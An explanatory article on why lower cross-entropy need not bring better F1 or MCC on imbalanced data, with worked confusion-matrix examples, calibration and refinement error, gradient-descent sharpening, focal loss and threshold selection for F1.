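# Why lower cross-entropy need not mean better F1 or MCC on imbalanced data, and what this shows about training on a proxy

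## Cross-entropy, F1 and MCC: what each one measures

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as fraudulent and honest card payments, or scans with and without a tumour. Developers usually train one by minimising cross-entropy, which depends on the probabilities the program outputs. They then judge it by F1 or the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which depend only on its yes-or-no labels. F1 and MCC usually improve as cross-entropy falls, but when one class is rare, a model with lower cross-entropy can have a worse F1 or MCC than the model it replaced.

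By convention, the rare class is the positive one, and its share of the data is the base rate. The dataset in TensorFlow's tutorial *Classification on imbalanced data* has 492 frauds among 284,807 card transactions, a base rate of about 0.17%.

### From an input to a decision

Logistic regression, the simplest model in common use, multiplies each feature of a case (such as the amount of a payment or the hour) by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a score z, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns this score into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. A neural network computes z in a much more complicated way, but its last step is usually the same. Training either model means adjusting its weights.

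To turn a predicted probability into a decision, the developer needs a threshold, the probability at or above which the program labels a case positive. If a payment has a predicted fraud probability of 0.12, the program lets it through at a threshold of 0.5 but flags it at 0.1. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the documentation for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, distinguishes the statistical problem of predicting the chance of rain tomorrow from the decision whether to take an umbrella. The library uses a threshold of 0.5 unless the user changes it, though its documentation warns that this default suits few real uses. The best threshold for F1 or MCC is often not 0.5.

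### The confusion matrix and its scores

Once every case has a label and someone knows the true answers, each case falls into one of four cells. True positives (TP) are positives that the model labelled positive, and false negatives (FN) are positives that it missed. False positives (FP) are negatives that it wrongly flagged, and true negatives (TN) are negatives that it rightly left alone. The four counts make up the confusion matrix. Here is one for 100 cases, 10 of them positive:

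| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Actually positive | TP = 6 | FN = 4 |
| Actually negative | FP = 6 | TN = 84 |

All the usual scores come out of these four numbers.

| Score | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 90/100 = 0.90 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 12/22 = 0.55 |
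| MCC | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 480/975 = 0.49 |

Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that the model finds. Lowering the decision threshold produces more positive predictions, so recall rises or stays the same while precision tends to drop. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the smaller of the two, so F1 is high only when both are high. A model with precision 1.0 and recall 0.1 has an F1 of only 0.18, although the ordinary average is 0.55. The formula for F1 does not include true negatives.

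MCC is the Pearson correlation between the true classes and the model's labels, with both coded as ones and zeros. Its formula uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. It ranges from −1, when every label is wrong, to 1, when every label is right. Chicco and Jurman (2020) point out in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* that its expected value is 0 when labels are assigned by coin toss.

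### Why accuracy misleads when positives are rare

Accuracy is the highest score in the table above but the least informative. A rule that labels all 100 cases negative would also score 0.90, because 90 of them are negative.

This gets worse as the base rate falls. With 95 negatives and 5 positives, "always negative" has an accuracy of 0.95, but its recall is 0 and its F1 is 0/(0 + 0 + 5) = 0. The MCC formula gives 0/0 because the rule never predicts a positive. Chicco and Jurman replace the zeros in the confusion matrix with a tiny number and let it shrink, which gives a limit of 0, the usual convention. They also work through a classifier that finds 2 of 11 positives in 100 cases and raises one false alarm. Its accuracy is again 0.90, with an F1 of 0.29 and an MCC of 0.31. A fairly useful model, a poor one and a rule that always predicts negative can therefore all have an accuracy of 0.90.

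*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts an early example of this problem. In 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experimental tornado-forecasting programme. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time, because tornadoes occurred on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions. Finley caught 28 of them, missed 23 and raised 72 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.37 and an MCC of 0.38. His forecasts therefore showed modest skill, while always forecasting "no tornado" shows none.

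Gilbert and others proposed better measures. Gilbert's first, TP/(TP + FP + FN), always rises and falls with F1, and the one M. H. Doolittle proposed in 1885 is the square of what is now called the MCC. Researchers have therefore had good alternatives to accuracy for well over a century. Yet Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent research competitions and found that organisers often gave no convincing argument for the metric they used to rank systems.

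### Cross-entropy and the true probability

Cross-entropy needs no threshold. For a single positive case to which the model gave probability p, the loss is −ln p. For a negative case it is −ln(1 − p). The cross-entropy of a data set of n cases, also known as log loss, is the average. With y = 1 for positives and y = 0 for negatives:

Cross-entropy = −(1/n) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The cross-entropy loss on a positive case is 0.105 at a predicted probability of p = 0.9, 0.693 at p = 0.5, 2.303 at p = 0.1 and 4.605 at p = 0.01. One confident mistake at p = 0.01 adds as much to the total loss as about 44 positives at p = 0.9.

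The reason to trust this loss is that its expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probability. Suppose that a share q of the cases with some given set of features is positive, and that the model outputs p for all of them. The expected loss per case, its slope, and the sign of the slope are:

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

L′(p) = −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p))

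L′(p) < 0 when p < q, L′(p) = 0 when p = q, and L′(p) > 0 when p > q

The expected loss falls as p increases to q, then rises. With q = 0.1, it is 0.325 at p = 0.1, 0.441 at p = 0.3 and 0.470 at p = 0.01. No model that sees only the features can expect a loss below 0.325 on these cases, because the features don't determine which of them are positive.

Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule, and a strictly proper one if the true probability is the only minimum, as it is here. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to weather forecasting, where in 1950 Glenn Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their estimates. The same mathematics applies to training, where minimising the average loss pushes p towards q for every kind of input, given enough data and a flexible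 enough model. Minimising cross-entropy is also equivalent to maximum likelihood, the classical statistical method of choosing the model under which the observed data are most probable.

This establishes where the minimum lies, but not which of two imperfect models is better. The Brier score, (p − y)², is also strictly proper, yet it can rank models differently from cross-entropy. If q is still 0.1, a model that outputs 0.01 has an expected cross-entropy of 0.470, and a model that outputs 0.25 has 0.398, so the second is better by cross-entropy. Their expected Brier scores are 0.098 and 0.113, so the first is better by Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. The meaning of "better probabilities" therefore depends on the scoring rule used.

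### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 30% of the cases it scores at 0.3 are positive. Checking this requires a group of cases. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of ten cases at a confidence of 0.7. A classifier that is right on seven of them is perfectly calibrated on that data, despite getting three wrong.

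Good probabilities are calibrated and also separate riskier cases from the rest. In the earlier example of 100 cases with 10 positives, a model that outputs 0.10 for every case is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one case from another. A second model outputs 0.30 for 20 cases, 6 of them positive, and 0.05 for the other 80, 4 of them positive. It is just as well calibrated, and it separates the cases by risk. Its cross-entropy is therefore lower, at 0.281 compared with 0.325 for the constant model.

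Researchers commonly measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines it as the average absolute gap between a stated probability and the frequency of positives among the cases that received it. If the two-group model had output 0.60 for its 20 riskier cases, the gap would be 0.30 on a fifth of the data, giving an error of 0.06. Its cross-entropy would rise to 0.318, nearly as high as the constant model's.

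A proper loss does not guarantee calibration in practice, because training data are finite and the model's form is limited. Lane cites many studies in which classifiers were overconfident, and newer work in which recent image models were among the best calibrated.

### Why F1 and MCC are not training losses as they stand

If F1 is what matters, the obvious thing would be to train on F1. There are two obstacles, and both apply equally to MCC.

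One is that F1 is flat almost everywhere. Developers train these models by gradient descent: they compute how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this many thousands of times. This works only if the loss has a slope. If a small change in the weights raises a positive case from p = 0.42 to 0.43, with a threshold of 0.5, the prediction has improved but the case is still a false negative. All four counts stay the same, and so does F1, while the case's cross-entropy falls from 0.868 to 0.844. F1 changes only when a case crosses the threshold, so its plot against the weights looks like a staircase. *Bridging the Gap* (Tsoi, Candon and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to the step function that turns probabilities into labels, whose derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does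 not exist. For cross-entropy, the slope with respect to the score z is p − y, which is −0.58 in this example and never exactly zero at a finite score.

The other obstacle is that F1 is not an average over cases. If the 100 cases in the first table are split into two halves of 50, the first half might have 2 positives, both of which the model finds without a false alarm, for an F1 of 1. The second half then has 8 positives, of which the model finds 4, with 6 false alarms, for an F1 of 8/18 = 0.44. The average of the two halves is 0.72, but F1 on the whole set is 0.55. Cross-entropy on the whole set always equals the average of its values on two equal halves.

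This matters because developers usually compute the loss on small random batches rather than on all the data at once. When the loss is an average over examples, the slope on a batch equals, in expectation, the slope on the full data. This is not guaranteed for F1. Tsoi and colleagues, who train on a smoothed version of F1, acknowledge that their method has this limitation but find that large enough batches work well in practice.

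For the same reason, how much a correct prediction adds to F1 depends on the other predictions. In a set of 100 cases with 10 positives and 6 false alarms, finding the first positive raises F1 by 0.118, while finding the tenth raises it by 0.049. Each raises accuracy by 0.01. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that even the best label for a case can depend on the other cases in its batch. A case with probability 0.1 should be labelled positive if it has the highest probability in the batch. If the same case is in a batch with a great many others at 0.5, labelling it positive lowers the expected F1.

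Gradient descent cannot optimise F1 or MCC, so developers minimise a smooth stand-in called a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy. They reason that lower cross-entropy gives better probabilities, which lead to better decisions and therefore a higher F1 or MCC.

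## How the loss can fall while the decisions stay the same or get worse

Cross-entropy can fall without any decision changing, because it depends on the predicted probabilities, which can improve without crossing the decision threshold. It can also fall while the decisions get worse, if small decreases in loss on many easy cases outweigh larger increases on a few hard cases that cross to the wrong side of the threshold.

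### Sharpening

Sharpening means moving the probabilities of already correct predictions closer to 0 or 1 without changing any decision. Training does this because the slope of the loss in the score z, or logit, is p − y, which never quite reaches zero. (This slope is the slope in p, (p − y)/(p(1 − p)), times the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p).) For a positive case at p = 0.99, the slope in z is −0.01, so gradient descent still pushes the logit up even though the model already classifies the case correctly.

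Suppose a model separates its training data perfectly, so that every positive case has a logit above 0 and every negative case one below 0. Now multiply all the logits by a constant k. If mᵢ is the original size of case i's logit, ignoring its sign, the loss becomes:

L(k) = (1/n) Σ ln(1 + e^(−k·mᵢ))

Every term in the loss shrinks towards zero as k grows. No logit changes sign, so no case crosses a threshold of 0.5, and F1 and MCC both stay at 1. At another threshold some labels might flip, but the cases keep their order, so moving the threshold restores the old labels. The best F1 and best MCC that any threshold can reach therefore don't depend on k.

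On new cases the model will usually make mistakes, and a larger k increases the loss from each one. For example, if a test set has 100 cases, 10 of them positive, and the model misses 4 positives and raises 4 false alarms, its F1 is 0.60 and its MCC is 0.56. For simplicity, suppose every logit is +1 or −1 before scaling. A correct prediction then has a loss of ln(1 + e^(−k)), and a wrong one has a loss that is higher by k. Since 8 of the 100 predictions are wrong, the test loss is the training loss plus 0.08k.

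| k | Probability given to the predicted class | Training loss | Test loss | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.393 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.287 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.407 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.800 | 0.60 |

The test loss falls by 27% from k = 1 to k = 2, reaches its minimum of 0.279 at k = 2.44, and then rises. At the minimum, the model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.92, which is exactly the share of its labels that are correct. The model makes the same 100 decisions in every row, though someone who watched only the test loss would think it improved and then got worse.

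### Why training keeps sharpening

Nobody multiplies the logits by hand. Gradient descent does it unprompted, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved for linear models such as logistic regression. Their theorem applies when the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some weighted sum of the features is above zero for every positive case and below zero for every negative one. After t steps the weights are:

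w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the maximum-margin separator, a fixed vector whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training cases. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows like ln ln t in the worst case. Because the first term grows without limit, the weight vector keeps getting longer while its direction converges.

The proof depends on the exponential tail of the loss. Once all the logits are large, each case contributes roughly e^(−m) to the gradient, where m is again the size of its logit. The cases nearest the boundary have the smallest m, so they soon contribute almost all of the gradient, and these same cases determine the maximum-margin boundary.

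The length of the weights corresponds to k, so k grows like ln t, and the training loss falls like 1/t. Ignoring constants, k = 5 in the table above corresponds to about 150 steps and k = 10 to about 22,000. The direction of the weights improves far more slowly than the loss, with an error that shrinks like 1/ln t for almost all datasets. This is one reason to keep training when the training loss is already tiny.

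A corollary is that if even one validation case lies on the wrong side of the maximum-margin boundary, the total validation loss eventually grows at least in proportion to ln t. The decisions may meanwhile be improving, since the boundary is still moving towards a wider margin.

The theorem assumes plain gradient descent with a small fixed step and no penalty on large weights. Soudry and colleagues give an example in which Adam, a variant that adapts its step size, reaches a different boundary. For deep networks they prove only special cases, such as training a single layer, and otherwise rely on experiment. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, and the length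 of the last layer's weights doubled. They concluded that developers should use validation error rather than validation loss to decide when to stop training.

Two other experiments made this pattern well known. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) tracked the test loss and test error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Both dropped at once when they cut the step size to a tenth at epoch 250. The loss then slowly rose while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. In their account, the network had overfitted the loss but not the decisions.

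In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and computed the test loss separately for the cases it classified correctly and incorrectly. From epoch 150, the average loss on the correct cases kept falling. All of the rise in test loss came from the incorrect cases, on which the network grew steadily more confident. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to growing weights, as the theorem for linear models would suggest.

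The usual fix is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced as a way to calibrate networks. After training, the developer divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature, chosen to minimize cross-entropy on held-out data. With two classes, this amounts to choosing k = 1/T in the table above. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any predicted label. These networks are old, and Lane's review found some newer image models much better calibrated. But the theorem applies to any model that can separate its training data, old or new, and such a model can keep lowering its training loss by scaling up its logits.

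### A lower loss with worse decisions

A model can also have lower cross-entropy but make worse decisions. Model A is the k = 1.39 model from the table, so it outputs either 0.8 or 0.2. Model C scores the same 100 cases and outputs either 5/9 (0.56) or 5/91 (0.055).

| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Higher output | 0.8 for 6 positives, 4 negatives | 0.56 for 5 positives, 4 negatives |
| Lower output | 0.2 for 4 positives, 86 negatives | 0.055 for 5 positives, 86 negatives |
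| Cross-entropy | 0.334 | 0.255 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| MCC | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Model C finds one fewer positive than A and produces as many false alarms, yet its loss is lower by almost a quarter. Changing the threshold doesn't help C, because each model has only two distinct outputs. The only alternatives are to label every case positive, which gives an F1 of 0.18, or none, which gives an F1 of 0.

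Adding up the loss by type of case shows where C gains.

| Total loss on | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| the 10 positives | 7.8 | 17.4 |
| the 4 false alarms | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| the other 86 negatives | 19.2 | 4.9 |
| all 100 cases | 33.4 | 25.5 |

C's loss on the positives is more than twice A's. On the 86 easy negatives, C's loss is 14.3 lower than A's, nearly double the overall difference of 7.9. Both models label these 86 cases correctly, so the cases contribute the same to F1 and MCC under either model. Each one adds only 0.22 to A's loss and 0.06 to C's, but there are 86 of them and only 10 positives.

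At model A's outputs, the loss has a slope of 0.2 in the logit of each easy negative, or 17.2 in total. Its slope is −0.8 for each of the four missed positives, or −3.2 in total. A model flexible enough to treat the two groups separately can lower the negatives' logits and raise the positives'. A model that has to move them together will lower both, because the total slope for the easy negatives is more than five times as large in magnitude.

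### Calibration error and refinement error

Part of A's high loss comes from poor calibration rather than from failing to tell the classes apart. Only 60% of the ten cases it scores at 0.8 are positive, and only 4.4% of the ninety it scores at 0.2 are. Replacing 0.8 with 0.6 and 0.2 with 0.044 would lower the loss to 0.231, below C's 0.255, without changing any labels at a threshold of 0.5. Model C is already perfectly calibrated, so recalibrating it cannot lower its loss.

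This correction divides cross-entropy into two parts. For each probability p that a model outputs, let c be the share of positives among the cases that receive it. Then, averaging over all cases:

Cross-entropy = calibration error + refinement error

Calibration error = average of c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p))

Refinement error = average of −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c)

Calibration error is zero when p = c everywhere. Refinement error depends only on how the model groups the cases, not on the numbers it attaches to the groups. The split is old, but Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) proved in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that refinement error is the lowest loss achievable by remapping the model's outputs, and calibration error is how much the best remapping lowers the loss. A developer can therefore estimate both parts by recalibrating the model and measuring how far the loss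 falls.

| | Cross-entropy | Calibration error | Refinement error | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.334 | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.60 |
| Model C | 0.255 | 0 | 0.255 | 0.53 |

A is the better model by refinement error, as it is by F1 and MCC. Its raw loss was higher because it was less well calibrated, which is easy to fix afterwards.

The choice of recalibration method matters when positives are rare. Temperature scaling multiplies all the logits by the same number, and A's two logits are equal and opposite, so its two outputs always add up to 1. The lowest loss it can reach is 0.279, with outputs of 0.92 and 0.08. That is still worse than C, and it makes A more confident about its false alarms, because the group that now gets 0.92 is only 60% positive. Platt scaling, an older method, also adds a constant, so that the new logit is az + b. With a = 1.25 and b = −1.33, it gives 0.6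 and 0.044. Berta and colleagues prove that temperature scaling removes all of the calibration error in an idealised model with bell-shaped classes of equal size, but they add that imbalanced data require the extra constant.

Even perfect calibration doesn't make cross-entropy a safe guide to F1. Suppose a third model outputs 0 for 50 of the negatives and 0.2 for the other 50 cases, which include all 10 positives. It is perfectly calibrated, and its loss of 0.250 is slightly lower than C's. But its best F1 is only 0.33, because finding the 10 positives means accepting 40 false positives, and its MCC is also 0.33, compared with 0.48 for C. The third model's loss is low because it rules out half of the data with certainty. That could be very valuable in a screening programme, but it does little for F1. Recalibration therefore removes one cause of disagreement between loss and F1, but another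 remains, because they reward different kinds of separation.

### Do the two errors fall together in training?

Berta and colleagues found that calibration and refinement error often reach their minimums at different points in training, which makes the split matter more in practice. In image networks, calibration error typically reaches its minimum first. Once the network separates the training set well, it becomes overconfident on new data while still getting better at distinguishing the classes. The epoch with the lowest validation loss is then a compromise that minimizes neither error.

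They therefore suggest ignoring calibration during training and correcting it at the end. After every epoch, the developer fits a temperature on the validation data and records the remaining loss as an estimate of refinement error. The developer then keeps the model from the epoch with the lowest estimate. To test this, they trained two kinds of image network for 300 epochs, ten times on each of three datasets, holding out a tenth of the training data for validation. They fitted a temperature to every final model, so the comparison below tests only how the epoch was chosen.

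| Network and data | Test loss, epoch chosen by loss | Test loss, epoch chosen by refinement | Accuracy, by loss | Accuracy, by refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |

The loss fell by 2% to 4%. Accuracy rose by about half a point on CIFAR-10 and hardly changed on CIFAR-100. On the third dataset, photographs of house numbers, the two rules gave nearly the same results.

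They also ran a broader test on 196 tabular datasets, using a boosted-tree method and two neural networks. They split each dataset randomly five times and tried 30 settings per split. Choosing by refinement lowered the test loss on most of the datasets with at least 10,000 cases, and often improved accuracy too. On smaller datasets the results were too noisy to show which rule was better, because fitting even a single temperature can overfit a small validation set.

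These experiments are good evidence that the two errors separate in ordinary training, and that selecting a model by raw loss can favor one that is worse at telling classes apart. The evidence is indirect for rare positives, because Berta and colleagues judged decisions by accuracy and by how well the models ranked cases, and the classes in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are all the same size. With a base rate of 1%, adjusting the temperature alone would often be the wrong correction, as it was for model A.

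### Focal loss

A different response is to change the loss so that easy cases count for less. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known example, focal loss. Their detector examined about 100,000 candidate boxes per image, and nearly all of the boxes contained only background. Each background box added little to the loss, but together they outweighed the few boxes that contained objects, much as the 86 easy negatives outweigh the 10 positives in the example above.

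Let pₜ be the probability that the model gives to the true class, which is p for a positive case and 1 − p for a negative one. Cross-entropy is −ln pₜ. Focal loss multiplies this by a factor that shrinks as the prediction gets better:

Focal loss = −(1 − pₜ)^γ ln pₜ

With γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues got their best results with γ = 2, at which a case with pₜ = 0.9 contributes a hundredth of the loss it would under cross-entropy, while a badly misclassified case contributes almost as much as before. On COCO, a standard collection of images for object detection, focal loss raised average precision to 34.0, from 31.1 with the best class-weighted cross-entropy they found. Average precision depends on how the detector ranks its boxes, not on whether its probabilities are right.

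In the example of 100 cases, focal loss with γ = 2 reverses the verdict of cross-entropy. The easy negatives make up 57% of model A's cross-entropy but only 8% of its focal loss. A's average focal loss is 0.091 and C's is 0.146, so A now comes out ahead, as it does on F1 and MCC. The pull on the weights changes too. Mukhoti and colleagues show that the slope of focal loss is the slope of cross-entropy times a factor:

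φ(pₜ) = (1 − pₜ)^γ − γ pₜ (1 − pₜ)^(γ−1) ln pₜ

This is 0.11 at pₜ = 0.8 and 1.16 at pₜ = 0.2. The combined pull of A's easy negatives therefore drops from 17.2 to 1.9, while the pull of its missed positives rises from 3.2 to 3.7.

The main objection to focal loss is that it can get worse when the probabilities become correct, as the same example shows. Replacing A's outputs of 0.8 and 0.2 with the true frequencies of 0.6 and 0.044 raises its focal loss from 0.091 to 0.132. A loss that behaves this way is not a proper scoring rule. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. With two classes, the output that minimises it is always closer to 0.5 than the true probability, unless that probability is exactly 0, 0.5 or 1. For example, if 10% of a group of cases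 are positive, the minimising output with γ = 2 is about 0.31.

The distortion is harmless in one respect. Charoenphakdee and colleagues also proved that the minimiser keeps the order of the probabilities, and that the most probable class stays the same. They give an exact formula for undoing the distortion with two classes:

q = h(p) / (h(p) + h(1 − p)), where h(v) = v/φ(v)

Putting p = 0.306 into the formula gives q = 0.10. The formula needs no extra data, but it assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss. In experiments, it greatly improved the calibration of networks trained on the house-number photographs but made it worse on CIFAR-10. The proposed explanation is that large networks with limited data are already overconfident, and focal loss pushes them towards underconfidence, so the two errors can cancel out. Consistent with this, the best value of γ on CIFAR-10 rose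 from 0 for an 8-layer network to 2 for a 110-layer one, and to 3 when the larger network had only a tenth of the data.

This cancelling also explains why Mukhoti and colleagues could recommend an improper loss to improve calibration. They acknowledge in a footnote that focal loss is not proper in general. With γ = 3, it reduced the expected calibration error of a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 17.5% to 5.1%, and the test error hardly changed. But on a two-class set of film reviews, the same setting raised the calibration error from 7.4% to 16.1%. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that training with cross-entropy gave better calibration on most of 30 further datasets.

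Later work has connected focal loss to other methods, which makes it look less distinctive. In *Class Adaptive Network Calibration*, Liu, Rony and colleagues (2022) treat it as one of several penalties that keep a network's logits close together, and argue that using the same penalty strength for all classes is a disadvantage when some classes are rare. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (2024) shows that, with two classes, training on focal loss is equivalent to training on a proper loss with a fixed recalibration step built into the network. The curve of that step closely resembles that of temperature scaling.

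If so, much of the calibration benefit should be achievable with less effort after training. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang, Feng and Zhang, which found that changing the training loss improved calibration before recalibration but not after it. Mukhoti and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. On CIFAR-100, their 50-layer network still had a lower calibration error after temperature scaling, 2.0% compared with 3.4% for cross-entropy.

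This dispute matters less for F1 and MCC than it seems, because recalibration that preserves the order of the cases cannot change the best F1 or MCC that any threshold can reach. Focal loss can raise that best value only if its reweighting of the cases during training leads the model to rank them better, as it did for the object detector.

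## The best threshold for F1 and MCC is rarely one half

A model can have the lowest possible cross-entropy for its data and still have an F1 of 0. Suppose that, of 100 cases, 20 each have a true probability of 0.4 of being positive and the other 80 each have a true probability of 0.025. On average, 8 of the 20 and 2 of the 80 are positive, for a total of 10. A model that outputs these probabilities has an expected cross-entropy of 0.228, the lowest possible with the same features. But both probabilities are below the default threshold of 0.5, so the model labels nothing positive. Its F1 is therefore 0, and its MCC is also 0 by the usual convention.

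Labelling the 20 riskier cases positive gives 8 true positives, 12 false positives, 2 false negatives and 78 true negatives. F1 is then 16/30 = 0.53 and MCC is 600/1200 = 0.50. The developer can do this without changing the model, by lowering the threshold to 0.4 or any lower value above 0.025.

A model with worse probabilities can look better at 0.5. Suppose a second model overstates the risk of the 20 cases as 0.6:

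| Model | Outputs | Cross-entropy | F1 at 0.5 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.4 and 0.025 | 0.228 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Overstated risk | 0.6 and 0.025 | 0.244 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The default threshold of 0.5 doesn't suit F1 or MCC, but it is the best threshold for accuracy, because a positive label is more likely to be right than wrong only when the probability is above one half. In the example, labelling nothing positive gives an accuracy of 0.90, while labelling the 20 cases positive gives 0.86.

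### Why the best threshold for F1 is half the best F1

Lipton and colleagues proved that when probabilities are calibrated, the best threshold for F1 equals half of the best F1 that any threshold can reach. A short derivation starts by rewriting the formula. Let A be the number of actual positives, TP + FN, and let L be the number of cases labelled positive, TP + FP. The denominator of F1 is their sum:

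F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 2TP / (A + L)

Now take a case with probability p that currently has a negative label, and make the label positive. L rises by 1, TP rises by p on average, and A stays the same:

New F1 = (2TP + 2p) / (A + L + 1)

The change is an improvement when

(2TP + 2p)(A + L) > 2TP(A + L + 1)

2p(A + L) > 2TP

p > TP / (A + L) = F1/2

By the same algebra, removing a positive label raises F1 when p is below F1/2. When F1 is at its maximum, no label change can raise it, so every case with a probability above half that maximum must be labelled positive and every case below it negative.

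In the example, half of 0.533 is 0.267, which lies between 0.025 and 0.4 as it should. Any other threshold in that gap gives the same labels.

For calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold cannot exceed 0.5. It equals 0.5 only for a perfect classifier, whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, and almost any other threshold would work equally well there. The default of 0.5 can therefore be too high for F1 but never too low.

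The theorem's threshold depends on an F1 that is unknown until the threshold is set. We can find both by sorting the cases from highest to lowest probability and computing F1 with the top case labelled positive, then the top two, and so on. In the example, F1 rises from 0.07 with one positive label to 0.53 with 20, then falls to 0.52 with 21 and 0.18 with all 100. F1 stops rising when the next case has a probability below half the F1 reached so far.

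Lipton and colleagues also proved a version for scores that are not calibrated probabilities. The classifier with the best F1 labels a case positive when the ratio of positives to negatives among cases with the same score is at least TP/(TP + FP + FN), computed from that classifier's own counts. In the example this bound is 8/22 = 0.36. The ratio is 8/12 = 0.67 among the 20 riskier cases and 2/78 = 0.03 among the rest. The rule doesn't depend on the score a model gives each group, so the overstating model can reach the same best F1.

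Results on credit data show how well the half-of-F1 rule holds for real models. In *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, Holzmann and Klar (2024) predicted which of 150,000 borrowers would fall seriously behind on a debt, holding out a fifth of the data for testing. They used logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting. They also made a harder version of the task by discarding four fifths of the positives. The table compares the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test data with half of that F1.

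| Model | Base rate | Best F1 | Half of it | Best threshold found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6.7% | 0.309 | 0.155 | 0.123 |
| Random forest | 6.7% | 0.449 | 0.225 | 0.220 |
| Gradient boosting | 6.7% | 0.446 | 0.223 | 0.218 |
| Logistic regression | 1.4% | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.043 |
| Random forest | 1.4% | 0.183 | 0.092 | 0.126 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.4% | 0.189 | 0.095 | 0.145 |

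At a base rate of 6.7%, the rule is almost exact for the two tree methods. It is less accurate for logistic regression and at the lower base rate, where the test data contain only about 400 positives. Poor calibration and chance could both explain the gaps. A threshold of 0.5 is still far too high in all six rows.

### How the label of one case depends on the others

The threshold depends on the best F1 for the whole set, so it can move when the other cases change. This explains the earlier example, in which one case has probability 0.1 and a great many others have probability 0.5. Labelling all the others positive gives an F1 of about 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3.

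The same happens in less extreme batches. If a case with probability 0.3 is added to the 100 cases above, it lies above the threshold of 0.267, and labelling it positive raises F1 slightly, from 0.528 to 0.530. If the 20 riskier cases each had a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.4, the best F1 for the 100 cases would be 0.84 and the threshold 0.42. The added case should then get a negative label, even though its own probability is still 0.3.

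If a missed positive is always c times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1/(1 + c) for every batch. Maximising F1 instead amounts to using a value of c that depends on how easy the batch is. That value is 2.75 when the best F1 is 0.53 and 1.4 when the best F1 is 0.84.

In large batches drawn from one population, the best F1 and the threshold that achieves it vary little from batch to batch. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012), in *Optimizing F-Measures*, proved that a fixed threshold then does almost as well as choosing the labels separately for each batch, provided that no large group of cases shares the same probability. The threshold's dependence on the batch matters mainly when batches are small or differ in their mix of cases.

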